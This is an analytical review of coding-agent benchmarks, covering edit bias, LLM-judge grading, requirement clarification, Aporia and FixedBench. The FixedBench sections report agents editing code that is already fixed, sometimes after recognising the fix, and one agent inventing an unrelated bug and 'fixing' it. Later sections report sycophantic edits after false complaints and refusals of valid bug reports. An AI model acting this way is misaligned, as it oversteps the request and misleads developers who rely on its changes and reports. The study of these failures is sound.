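| Shallow explanation: vague or incomplete details | 38.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% | 28.2% |
| Missed context: does not retrieve the relevant files | 17.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 18.9% |
| Edit bias: puts code changes ahead of studying the existing design | 10.4% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
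| Hallucination: refers to things that do not exist | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

Edit bias ranked fourth of the five on average, although the paper's abstract describes it as prevalent. Misinterpretation was about twice as common as edit bias, and more common than missed context for all three models. In many misinterpretation cases, the agent had found the relevant code but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, which better search wouldn't fix.

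The percentages are shares of the answers that scored below 60%. If half of a model's answers scored that low, an edit-bias rate of 15.8% would amount to about 8% of all its answers. The breakdown leaves out answers that scored 60% or more, which could also contain needless code changes.

The label is rather uncertain because it depends on how the categories were defined. Yang and colleagues wrote their own categories after reading low-scoring answers, and each answer could go into only one. The adk-python answer could just as easily count as a misinterpretation, since GPT-5.2 misjudged what the user needed. A different judge, or the same judge with differently worded categories, might have classified many of the answers differently.

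The researchers checked by hand the answers that the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had labelled as edit bias. This could catch answers wrongly given that label, but not cases of edit bias that the judge had put in another category. They report no such check for the other four categories and no measure of agreement between the judge and a person. Gemini 3 Flash is also from the same family as Gemini 3 Pro, the model with the highest rate of edit bias. There is no sign that it favoured Gemini 3 Pro, but the two models may have similar standards for what counts as a sensible answer.

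The paper doesn't give the number of answers in the table or identify the Claude model. The percentages for Claude and Gemini are all whole numbers, as they would be with 100 answers each. But at least 130 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers must have scored below 60%, given its overall score of 51.3% and its 17.6% of perfect answers. The table may therefore cover only a sample, in which case GPT-5.2's 10.4% could represent only about ten answers.

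Yang and colleagues attribute edit bias to a lack of architectural understanding, but they didn't test this explanation. A model might understand the symlink and still do as the user asked. The scaffold might also encourage edits, since all the models ran in Claude Code, a tool for changing software. Asking the same questions with an instruction to diagnose the problem before proposing anything could help test these explanations. Edit bias also differs from action bias, which is changing code that should be left alone, since something did need to change in the adk-python case.

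### Grading by overall impression and by checklist

Yang and colleagues used a checklist because they distrusted the usual holistic method, in which an LLM judge gives an answer general ratings. Such judges can favour long, fluent answers whether or not they are correct. To compare the methods, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade three models five times with each method. For the holistic grades, the judge saw the question, the accepted answer and the model's answer, and rated the model's answer on five broad dimensions. The standard deviation and range in the table show how much the score varied across the five runs.

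| Model | Grading method | Average score | Standard deviation | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Holistic | 91.3% | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Checklist | 76.3% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Holistic | 85.4% | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Checklist | 71.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Holistic | 82.2% | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Checklist | 65.6% | 2.4 | 5.2 |

The same judge gave GPT-5.2 91.3% with holistic scoring and 76.3% with the other method. Someone who saw only the holistic score might conclude that GPT-5.2 had almost mastered these questions. The three models ranked in the same order under both methods, so the choice of method matters more for judging whether an answer is good enough than for ranking models.

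These checklist scores are about 14 points higher than the same models' scores in the main test, where GPT-5.2 scored 62.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 58.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 51.3%. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used an easier subset of the questions, since the increase is nearly the same for each model. The fair comparison for the 91.3% is the 76.3%, because comparing it with the 62.7% would exaggerate the effect of the grading method.

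Scores varied less with the checklist for all three models. Yang and colleagues say it cut the measurement error by more than half. That holds for Claude Opus 4.5, but the standard deviation fell by only about 40% for GPT-5.2 and a quarter for Gemini 3 Pro. Even with a checklist, regrading shifted scores by a few points, as much as the gap between the top four models in the main test.

One of the paper's cases shows how holistic grades go wrong. On a question about a project called Pulse, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a feature had full support, while the accepted answer called it a possible solution. In one run, the judge treated this as a serious error and gave 50%. In another, it treated the claim as useful elaboration and gave 90%. With the checklist, the judge gave 70% and noted in all five runs that Claude's answer had left out a second solution.

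The other case is a different question about adk-python. Two holistic grading runs each gave GPT-5.2's answer 80%, but one listed missing detail as a fault and the other listed too much detail. The checklist score was 30%, because the answer had an incomplete file path and didn't explain how the program stores the data. These cases are hand-picked, but they illustrate how an answer can score well with a grader that has no list of facts to look for.

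The experiment doesn't establish that fluency raised the holistic scores, because the researchers didn't hold the facts constant and vary the prose. The two methods also award marks for different things, so some of the 15-point difference for GPT-5.2 may come from the scales. If a checklist omits an important fact or rejects a valid alternative, all five runs will repeat the mistake, so consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate. Yang and colleagues didn't compare either method with human graders.

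### Newer models on harder questions

Models have improved a good deal since these tests. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 questions that professional engineers wrote about 11 repositories. Answering them requires running the software as well as reading it. The rubrics also come from human experts, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges each item separately. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item, so the pass rate is more comparable to *RepoProbe*'s share of perfect answers than to its overall score.

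On the leaderboard in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.3% of the questions in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 passed 40.8% in Codex. Claude Opus 5 passed 63.2% and GPT-6 Astra 59.1%, each plus or minus about five points. Astra's score may be too low, because Scale Labs flags it for refusals triggered by security filters, and these refusals count as failures. The scores from *RepoProbe* are therefore probably out of date as a guide to the best current models, although Opus 5 still omitted or got wrong at least one required fact on more than a third of the questions.

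Models that wrote longer answers tended to have higher pass rates. Scale Labs reports that the top models consistently wrote more than 1,200 words. A long answer has more room for required facts, and the top models also ran more experiments, so the extra length may reflect that work. But a checklist that covers only required facts does little to discourage unnecessary detail, which gives the developer more text to check.

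*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, May 2026) examined why the leading models of the time failed, using Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the failed rubric items into four categories. GPT models failed mostly because they left out information, often after running suitable experiments. For Claude models, the largest category (46%) was a lack of evidence from running the software. These models explained what the code should do when they had been asked what it actually did. Such an explanation can read well and follow the source closely even though the agent hasn't observed the behaviour it describes.

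Raghavendra and colleagues also relied on an LLM judge and their own categories, so their percentages don't reliably show how common edit bias is. The leaderboard doesn't either. It automatically fails any answer for which the agent changed the source code, but this check can't detect an agent that only recommends an unnecessary change, as GPT-5.2 did with the log folder.

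## Plans that rest on unasked questions: SWE-RPG and Aporia

A plan can name the right files and list sensible steps, yet depend on a choice the user never made. In the shop example, the agent decided by itself that `parse_price` should raise an error for every caller. Plans often have no obvious place for such choices. According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), the plan files that developers publish with open-source projects most often contain implementation steps, file locations and tests. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises approving a plan only once it also lists what the change excludes and which decisions people still have to make.

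SWE-RPG, a benchmark from August 2026, measures how often agents working alone fail because they missed something unstated in the request. Aporia, a prototype from April 2026, presents the programmer with questions about such unstated details before any code exists.

### An answer key for each stage

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java repositories, including 113 bug fixes and 50 new features. Each task comes from an accepted pull request (a proposed code change that others review before merging). The agent receives the original request and the repository as it stood before the change, and its patch succeeds if it passes the tests. The benchmark also has answer keys for two earlier stages, requirement clarification and planning.

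The clarification key lists the information a developer needed but the request didn't fully specify. Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten experienced engineers about the information they look for before coding, and sorted it into six kinds, such as the intended scope of a change, the format of an interface and the project's naming conventions. GPT-5.4 then compared each request with the repository and the accepted change, and wrote the missing points as question-and-answer pairs, with an average of 4.5 per task.

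The planning key lists about two steps per task, with about 12 constraints on how to carry them out. To check that a step was specific enough, the researchers had a coding agent follow it and compared the result with the matching part of the developer's patch. If the two didn't do the same thing, an agent revised the step. Two of the researchers reviewed every key.

### One task through the three stages

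One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data tables. According to the request, OpenRefine removes spaces from the start and end of values in tab-separated (TSV) files, even when the user has turned trimming off. The request doesn't specify whether other formats should change too. The clarification key states that only TSV imports should change and that comma-separated (CSV) files must behave as before.

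The planning key tells the agent to find the TSV branch of the import function, then to turn off automatic trimming in the settings of the library that parses the file. The developer's patch does this in two lines:

```java
settings.setIgnoreLeadingWhitespaces(false);
settings.setIgnoreTrailingWhitespaces(false);
```

An agent could go wrong at any stage, as in these invented examples. In a requirement failure, it might change CSV imports too because it assumes that every format should keep its spaces. In a planning failure, it might get the scope right but plan to restore the spaces after the library has parsed the file, when nothing records how many there were. In a coding failure, it might have the right plan but write only the first line, so that spaces at the end of a value still disappear.

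Suppose an agent changes CSV imports and also forgets the second line. Zhou and colleagues assign each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong, so this run counts as a requirement failure and the coding mistake doesn't appear in the figures. They diagnose only failed runs, so if no test covered spaces in CSV files, an agent that changed both formats correctly would pass and its misreading of the request would not be counted.

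### Where the runs failed

The researchers paired three scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode) with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. Each of the 18 pairings attempted every task twice. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the failed trajectories with the answer keys.

| Result | Share of all runs, lowest to highest pairing |
| --- | --- |
| Resolved | 17.8% to 49.7% |
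| First went wrong on requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| First went wrong in planning | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| First went wrong in code generation | 7.4% to 37.4% |

The percentages are shares of all runs, including successful ones. Across the pairings, agents resolved 31.5% of runs on average, and 46.7% first went wrong on requirements or planning, which is about two-thirds of the failures.

The planning and coding failure rates are minimums because an early error hides later ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, Codex resolved 40.5% of runs and Claude Code 39.3%. The judge classified 23.9% of Codex's runs as coding failures, but only 7.4% of Claude Code's. This gap doesn't show that Claude Code is better at coding, because 40.5% of its runs had already counted as requirement failures, against 26.4% for Codex, and it is unknown how many of those also contained faulty code.

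For the same reason, perfect clarification wouldn't turn every requirement failure into a success. Of the Claude Code runs without a requirement failure, about 66% succeeded (39.3 out of 59.5). If the other runs did equally well once the agent knew the requirements, the overall success rate would rise from 39.3% to about 66%. That may be optimistic, since tasks with obscure requirements are probably also harder to code.

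The judge's labels seem reasonably reliable. They matched the consensus of human reviewers in 46 of 50 failed runs, though with a sample of 50 the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. It is less clear what a requirement failure means, because the answer keys draw on the accepted pull request and the discussion around it, which the agents never saw. Agents could have found some of the missing points in the repository, but others may have been choices that the maintainers could have made differently. An agent that guessed differently from the maintainers would fail even if it had read the whole repository, because it needed to ask someone and the benchmark didn't allow that.

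The judge also measured how much of the planning key each scaffold's trajectories covered. The table averages over the six models.

| Scaffold | Where to edit | How to make the change | Constraints and validation | Runs resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

All three agents were better at finding where to edit than at working out how to make the change and what it must not break. A reviewer who reads a plan and recognises the right file has therefore checked the part that agents get right most often. OpenCode covered the least of the key but resolved slightly more runs than Claude Code, so fuller coverage didn't go with more correct patches. Perhaps OpenCode's trajectories contain less explanation, which would have given the judge less evidence that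 OpenCode understood the requirements. That could also have affected which stage the judge assigned OpenCode's failures to.

### What an answer is worth, early and late

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents ask a simulated client questions. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and each begins with an incomplete request for new software. A second model plays the client and answers from the full requirements. The study also tested two of the nine coding models under other conditions. The figures are the shares of tasks that passed every test.

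| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the client | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions asked at any time, including while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Answers clearly helped, but the first row makes the effect look larger than it is. The tests depend on details such as how to start the program and how to format its output, and an agent that guessed those wrong would fail even if it fully understood the client's business. The last row fits the estimate from SWE-RPG, since more than a quarter of the tasks still failed when the agent had every requirement.

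The agents also stopped asking questions too soon. When they chose to begin coding, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements across the nine models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. These averages exclude conversations of unusual length. An agent's decision to start coding is therefore weak evidence that it has asked enough.

The second and third rows favour settling questions before coding. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that asked during coding mixed up old assumptions with new answers. However, the comparison covers only two of the weaker models, and the client's requirements never changed, so an agent could commit to a plan early without the risk that the client would later want something else.

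In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly. They removed a piece of information from a task and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions a fully informed agent typically needed. Some of the tasks were code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of GitHub issues, and they ran these with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the missing information was the goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 46% of the tasks if they never received it, 86% if they received it at the 10% point, and 71% if they received it at the 90% point.

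The code-repair results mostly contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. They cover four kinds of missing information at five points in time, and agents did better with the answer than without it in 19 of the 20 combinations. Agents did waste more work when the answer came late, taking an average of 0.7 unnecessary actions before an early answer and 10.4 before the latest one. Each average rests on only 12 to 31 task-model pairs, so the smaller differences mean little.

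A coding agent can often recover from a wrong assumption if somebody corrects it. The agent always received that correction in the experiment, but in ordinary work a person has to notice the assumption first. A plan helps only if it makes the assumption visible.

### Aporia: questions before code

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a programmer adding access control to a conference management system. An ordinary agent writes a long plan, and one line in it says that authors won't see who reviewed their papers. The programmer finds this reasonable and approves the plan. He had wanted double-blind review, in which reviewers don't see the authors' names either, but the plan never presents this as a choice, so he doesn't think of it.

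With Aporia, an extension for the code editor VS Code, the programmer types in a goal and receives yes-or-no questions, five at a time. One question is whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Aporia gives arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code, and the programmer can add a comment, for example to request double-blind review. Aporia saves each answer in an editable list called the Decision Bank. It writes a set of tests for every decision, but changes the program itself only when the programmer tells it to implement the plan.

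The researchers compared Aporia with Claude Code, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 14 participants were six professional software engineers, six graduate students and two undergraduates. Each participant spent 25 minutes on one task with one tool, then 25 minutes on a different task with the other. The researchers varied the order. One task was to control who could see which details of a paper, and the other was to suggest suitable reviewers for it.

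Afterwards, participants described the rules they had implemented, without access to the code or the running program. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper's PDF.

Kasibatla and colleagues estimate that Aporia reduced conflicts by 79%, using a regression that adjusts for the task and the order. The unadjusted averages imply a reduction of about 61%. Participants described about 11 rules each, which works out to roughly 0.5 conflicts per person with Aporia and 1.25 with Claude Code. The regression also seems to treat each person's answers as independent, which would make the result (p < 0.001) look more certain than it is. Participants left fewer rules undescribed with Aporia (1.7 against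 2.6), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The study measured whether people knew what their code did, which matters for verification, but not whether the code was any better. Somebody who chose a poor rule and described it accurately would score well. Aporia also changed several things at once, so the improvement could have come from the questions, the list or the tests. The tests are the least likely cause, since 11 of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests that either tool wrote.

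Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, but the researchers counted every answered question as a decision, and clicking "yes" takes little thought. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. That participant also added a rule about people who had mentored or funded the authors, though the program didn't store that information. Still, nine participants said Aporia raised points they hadn't considered, and they rated mental effort about the same for both tools.

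### Plans that are hard to reopen

Three participants had trouble changing direction with Aporia. It offered little support for revising the goal partway through and didn't let them explain a change of mind in free conversation. Two participants preferred the "streamlined flow" of a conventional agent. Kasibatla and colleagues call this rigidity premature commitment. In research on notations, the term describes a tool that forces people to make decisions in a fixed order. Xu and colleagues use it in a different sense. Aporia also sometimes found flaws in tests it had written from a decision, but left them unfixed to avoid changing what the programmer had decided.

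A poor plan can also do harm when the agent follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories in which four models were given different plans as instructions. The standard plan raised the share of issues resolved, and so did reminding the agent of it, but a subpar plan gave worse results than no plan. An agent may follow a plan of its own less closely than an instructed one, but once a user has approved its plan, the agent has good reason to treat it as an instruction too.

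The case for explicit planning is stronger when the user hasn't worked out what they want, or when the request leaves out something the repository can't supply. Many of Aporia's participants said they would use it then, and would choose an ordinary agent for small edits with clear goals. The objection applies mainly to plans that record conclusions without the questions behind them. If the plan records "TSV only, because the request mentions no other format", a developer who later finds the same fault in CSV files can see which decision to reopen, which they couldn't do if the plan only named the TSV branch. Reading the code also raises questions that nobody could have asked at the start, so it makes sense to settle the known questions before coding and let the agent ask new ones later.

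Neither study measured how well plan approval works in commercial agents. In SWE-RPG, the agents worked alone, so nobody reviewed a plan. Participants in the Aporia study did review Claude Code's plans, but the study compared two whole tools and had no group that used Claude Code without approving a plan. It also didn't count how many wrong assumptions people caught before approving a plan. One participant, looking back on a Claude Code session, said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." To find out how common this is, researchers could put known wrong assumptions into otherwise good plans and count how many reviewers approve those plans.

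## Bug reports that need no fix: the FixedBench benchmark

A bug report also contains the assumption that the bug still exists. Suppose a colleague repairs the nightly import in the shop example but forgets to close the ticket, and a coding agent picks it up a week later. The agent should notice the repair, report it and leave the code alone. An agent that changes the code anyway shows action bias. FixedBench, a benchmark from May 2026, measures how often agents do this.

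### Code that somebody has already repaired

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, picked 200 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified, committed the developers' fix to each repository, and then gave the agent the original bug report. Any change to production code counted as a failure, but agents could add tests, comments and documentation. A model that had memorised the fix from its training data had no advantage, because the correct patch was empty.

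The researchers tested five models in four scaffolds: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex CLI, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. To save money, they ran most of the follow-up experiments on only Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Two of the five researchers work at LogicStar, a company that promotes its own benchmarks of coding agent failures, so they have some commercial interest in the result.

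In the easier version of the test, the agent could read the repository's Git history, where the fix was the most recent change, and could run the software straight away. In the harder version, the researchers deleted the history, and the agent had to install the packages it needed.

Given only the bug report, the models made unnecessary edits in 35% to 65% of cases in the favourable version, with Sonnet 4.6 at 35% and GPT-5.4 mini at 39.5%. In the harder version, which lacked both the history and the working environment, the rates rose to 50% for Sonnet 4.6 and 47.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Because both were removed together, it is unclear which mattered more. Even when the repository already contained a correct test for the repaired bug, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 27.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 30%.

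Every report in FixedBench is out of date, so these figures aren't the rates of unnecessary edits in ordinary work. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up up to 49% of bug reports, but a duplicate may describe a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

The rates also depend on the tasks. In a blog post, ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich lab where the benchmark originated, reports results for a different sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less well-known repositories. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in only 24% of those cases, compared with 60.5% in FixedBench. GLM-5 and the Claude models did so in about 50%.

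Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had run a smaller test of the same kind in March, with ten tasks and four other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models submitted a change in 60% to 90% of runs. But Mehta counted every non-empty patch as a failure, even one that only added a test. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69% of the runs that counted as successes. Under Mehta's rule, its success rate could have fallen from 65% to about 20%.

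### Four ways of asking

Gloaguen and colleagues gave each bug report to Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini with four different sets of instructions. The table shows how often the models correctly left the production code unchanged.

| Prompt | Added instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet 4.6, harder version | GPT-5.4 mini, harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue only | None | 65.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
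| Edit | Edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the issue; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 85.0% |

In FixedBench, asking the models to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini significantly worse. In ETH SRI's sample, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate slightly, from 24% to 30%, so the harm may not be general. Adding the option to do nothing helped both models, and raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate sharply, to 88.5% in FixedBench and 77% in ETH SRI's sample.

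The option to abstain didn't make the agents worse at fixing real bugs. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.5% of the original, unrepaired tasks with the option and 72.0% when given only the issue. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 65.5% with the option and 60.8% with only the issue.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from presenting inaction as a successful outcome. This is plausible, but the wording of the prompts allows a simpler explanation. The reproduce prompt includes the instruction "Then fix the issue" but doesn't cover what to do if there is nothing to fix. An agent that reproduced nothing and then changed something was, in a sense, following instructions. The better prompt makes the instruction to fix conditional and forbids changes when the bug is absent. To separate these effects, researchers could ask an agent to reproduce the bug and report what it found, without mentioning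 fixing or abstaining.

### Not checking, and editing after checking

The second half of the paper analyses Sonnet 4.6's runs. The researchers read 50 trajectories, defined ten kinds of behaviour, and then had GPT-5.4 label the rest. When given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the production code unchanged in 130 of 200 runs and edited it in the other 70.

| Behaviour | Runs that left the code alone | Runs that edited it |
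| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked at the Git history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before any edit | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Recognised that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

In 49 of the 70 runs with unnecessary edits, the agent did not try to reproduce the bug before its first edit. About half of the successful runs also skipped reproduction, so it wasn't essential. Many of the agents in those successful runs probably saw the fix in the Git history or in the code. But in 52 of the 70 runs with unnecessary edits, the judge found no sign that the agent had recognised the fix in any way.

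ETH SRI gives an example of this from Django. GPT-5.4 mini immediately edited the code that opens a PostgreSQL command line, ran the relevant test only afterwards, and then submitted the unnecessary change. When given the option to abstain, the same model tried to reproduce the bug first and made no changes.

In the other 18 runs, or 25.7%, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was fixed and edited the code anyway. Missing verification can't explain these runs, because the agent had already reached the right answer. ETH SRI describes a similar case in which GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had fixed the reported bug, then invented a bug in unrelated code and "fixed" that. A scaffold that enforced a check before the first edit could prevent the Django mistake, but it probably wouldn't prevent this one.

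These two causes also help explain why the reproduce prompt did so little for Sonnet 4.6. The extra checking helped the agent recognise that the bug was already fixed in 159 runs, up from 136. But it left the code alone in only 131, so in at least 28 runs it recognised the fix and still made an edit. The prompt made this mistake more common, even as it reduced the number of runs in which the agent missed the fix. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, the agent recognised the fix in 162 runs and left the code alone in 161.

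Gloaguen and colleagues take this as evidence that the main problem is what the agent believes counts as success, which fits the comparison between the two prompts. But with the bug report alone, about three-quarters of the unnecessary edits came from runs in which the agent never recognised the fix, so missing verification was the larger problem there.

All these counts depend on the judge. On 50 runs that humans also labelled, 80.5% of the judge's labels matched the human labels, and the judge found 75% of the labels that the humans had assigned. The researchers withheld the model's reasoning from the judge because they found that it misled the judge. If Sonnet 4.6 recognised a fix only in its reasoning, the judge would have missed it, so more than 18 agents may have recognised a fix and carried on.

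It is also unclear how much harm the edits did, as the researchers don't report how often they broke something that had worked. In 87% of the runs with unnecessary edits, the agent fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one, and in 47% it made an edit that didn't change what the program did. A run could have both labels, and the judge used the second more freely than the human readers did. Some of the similar problems may have been real bugs that a maintainer would have wanted fixed, though perhaps not in the same patch.

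### Bugs that somebody has half fixed

An agent could score 100% on the repaired tasks by never editing anything. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore also tested agents on 150 tasks in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had tried and failed to fix the bug, so the agent still needed to change the code. The next table shows how often each model edited production code on both sets of tasks.

| State of the code | Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 edited | GPT-5.4 mini edited |
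| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully fixed (no edit needed) | Issue only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Fully fixed (no edit needed) | Abstain or fix | 19.5% | 11.5% |
| Partly fixed (edit needed) | Issue only | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Partly fixed (edit needed) | Abstain or fix | 18.7% | 6.4% |

The prompt that prevented unnecessary edits also prevented necessary ones on the partly fixed bugs, raising the wrongful abstention rate from 70.7% to 81.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 77.3% to 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini.

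But both models already did badly on these bugs. Given only the issue, they edited the code less often when it needed an edit than when it didn't. A general urge to change code would have produced many edits in both situations. It seems more likely that the agents couldn't tell a good fix from a bad one, and that the prompt made them less willing to edit whether or not an edit was needed.

The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, because the partly fixed set contains only bugs that GPT-5 nano couldn't solve. On the original versions of those tasks, without the failed fix, Sonnet 4.6 resolved only 27.3% and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%. With the failed fix in place and the issue-only prompt, they resolved 8.7% and 5.3%. The plausible but wrong patch seems to have misled the agents, as it might mislead a human reviewer.

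Whether the abstain-or-fix prompt is worth using depends on whether more reports describe bugs that are already fixed or bugs that are only partly fixed. For Sonnet 4.6, it prevented 31 unnecessary edits in 200 repaired tasks. In the 150 partly fixed tasks, it led the agent to leave 16 more bugs untouched, but most of those attempts would have failed anyway, so the number of bugs resolved fell only from 13 to 9. Leaving a bug unfixed may still be worse than making an unnecessary edit if somebody then closes the ticket.

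*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) found a similar trade-off in newer Gemini models. The models made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of a simulated user's false complaints about working code. Telling Gemini 3.5 Flash to stand firm unless it saw new evidence made it ignore more than half of the valid bug reports on unfinished work.

Bui's own method did better on both counts. Before reading the user's message, the agent wrote down its main claims about the code, the checks behind them and its confidence in each. Unnecessary edits fell to between 23% and 50%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. Eleven reports is a very small sample, and the agents had written and tested the code themselves, so they had a record that an agent handling an old ticket about somebody else's code would lack. Still, the result suggests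 that an agent with evidence about which parts of the code work can make fewer needless edits without ignoring real bugs.

### More reasoning

More reasoning helped only slightly when Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini with the issue-only prompt at four levels of reasoning effort. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. This suggests that too little reasoning was not the main reason it edited repaired code.

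The rate rose at every step, but the total increase was 4.3 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. The main experiment also ran GPT-5.4 mini at extra high effort with the same prompt, and the rate there was 60.5%. Repeating the test therefore seems to have changed the rate by more than the effort setting did.

The researchers report that the trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.083). But with only four effort levels, even a perfectly steady rise can't produce a lower p-value on the test they used, so the result couldn't have been significant. The better argument is that any benefit was small compared with the 28 points that GPT-5.4 mini gained from the abstain-or-fix prompt. The researchers varied effort only for GPT-5.4 mini, and not on partly fixed bugs, where more thought about the existing patch might have been more useful.

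### Bugs that do need a fix

Action bias on repaired code doesn't imply that agents change too much on every task. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 6,728 successful patches that 18 models, most of them newer, had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. The researchers undid each block of changed code in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

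On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own patches. The agents did 2.3 points better than the developers on this check, but 4.5 points worse on a second one that used the developers' patches as a reference and so probably favoured them. Both differences are modest. The agents' patches were more than twice as long as the developers', but on this benchmark most of the extra material was tests and documentation.

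So an agent may be about as restrained as a developer when it has a real bug to fix, and still edit code that has already been repaired in a third of cases or more. Agents may fail on FixedBench more because they accept the report's claim that there is a bug than because they tend to make needless changes. Goel and colleagues looked only at patches that solved the issue, though, and failed attempts could easily contain more needless code.

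### Does training cause the bias?

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that action bias comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever behaviour earns a reward is strengthened. If every task requires a code change, training never rewards an empty patch. The model then has an incentive to submit some patch, however doubtful, and no incentive to find out whether one is needed.

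Published training methods fit this description. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that 24 of the 39 issue-solving models it lists from after February 2025 used reinforcement learning, and notes that developers build training tasks in much the same way as benchmarks. In SWE-bench, each task has at least one test that fails until somebody changes the code. *SWE-World* (2026) also defines a training task by the tests that a correct fix must pass. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent that exhausts its budget has to submit whatever it has written, so that unfinished work can still earn a reward. The researchers introduced this rule to keep training stable, but it also means that an agent hands in a patch even if it hasn't reached a conclusion.

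FixedBench doesn't test the explanation, because it compares finished models and prompts, not versions of the same model with different training. The training tasks of the four closed models also aren't public. If training had simply taught the models always to submit a patch, GPT-5.4 mini probably wouldn't have left the code alone on 77% of the partly fixed bugs without any encouragement. The usual training task starts from code that nobody has tried to repair, so the models may lack practice at judging somebody else's fix, which would explain their mistakes on both kinds of task.

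Another possibility is that the models defer to the user, who has told them there is a bug. ETH SRI found that success on repaired code correlated with how readily the models objected to nonsensical requests on another benchmark, but not with their coding ability on SWE-bench. Such deference may come from the part of training that rewards answers people like, in which case adding different coding tasks might not remove it.

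A direct test would train two copies of an open model, one on ordinary tasks and the other on a mixture that included repaired code, with a reward for leaving that code unchanged. The mixture would also need partly fixed bugs, where an empty patch earns no reward. Otherwise the second copy might learn to abstain whenever it saw a recent fix, as the agents often did with the abstain-or-fix prompt.

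## Requiring evidence before an edit: the ECLoop experiment

An agent prompted to check before it edits, as with the abstain-or-fix prompt in FixedBench, can still edit without checking. ECLoop, a program that Xu and colleagues described in July 2026, blocks an edit until the agent has looked at certain code. It is meant to prevent premature commitment, which is acting on too little evidence.

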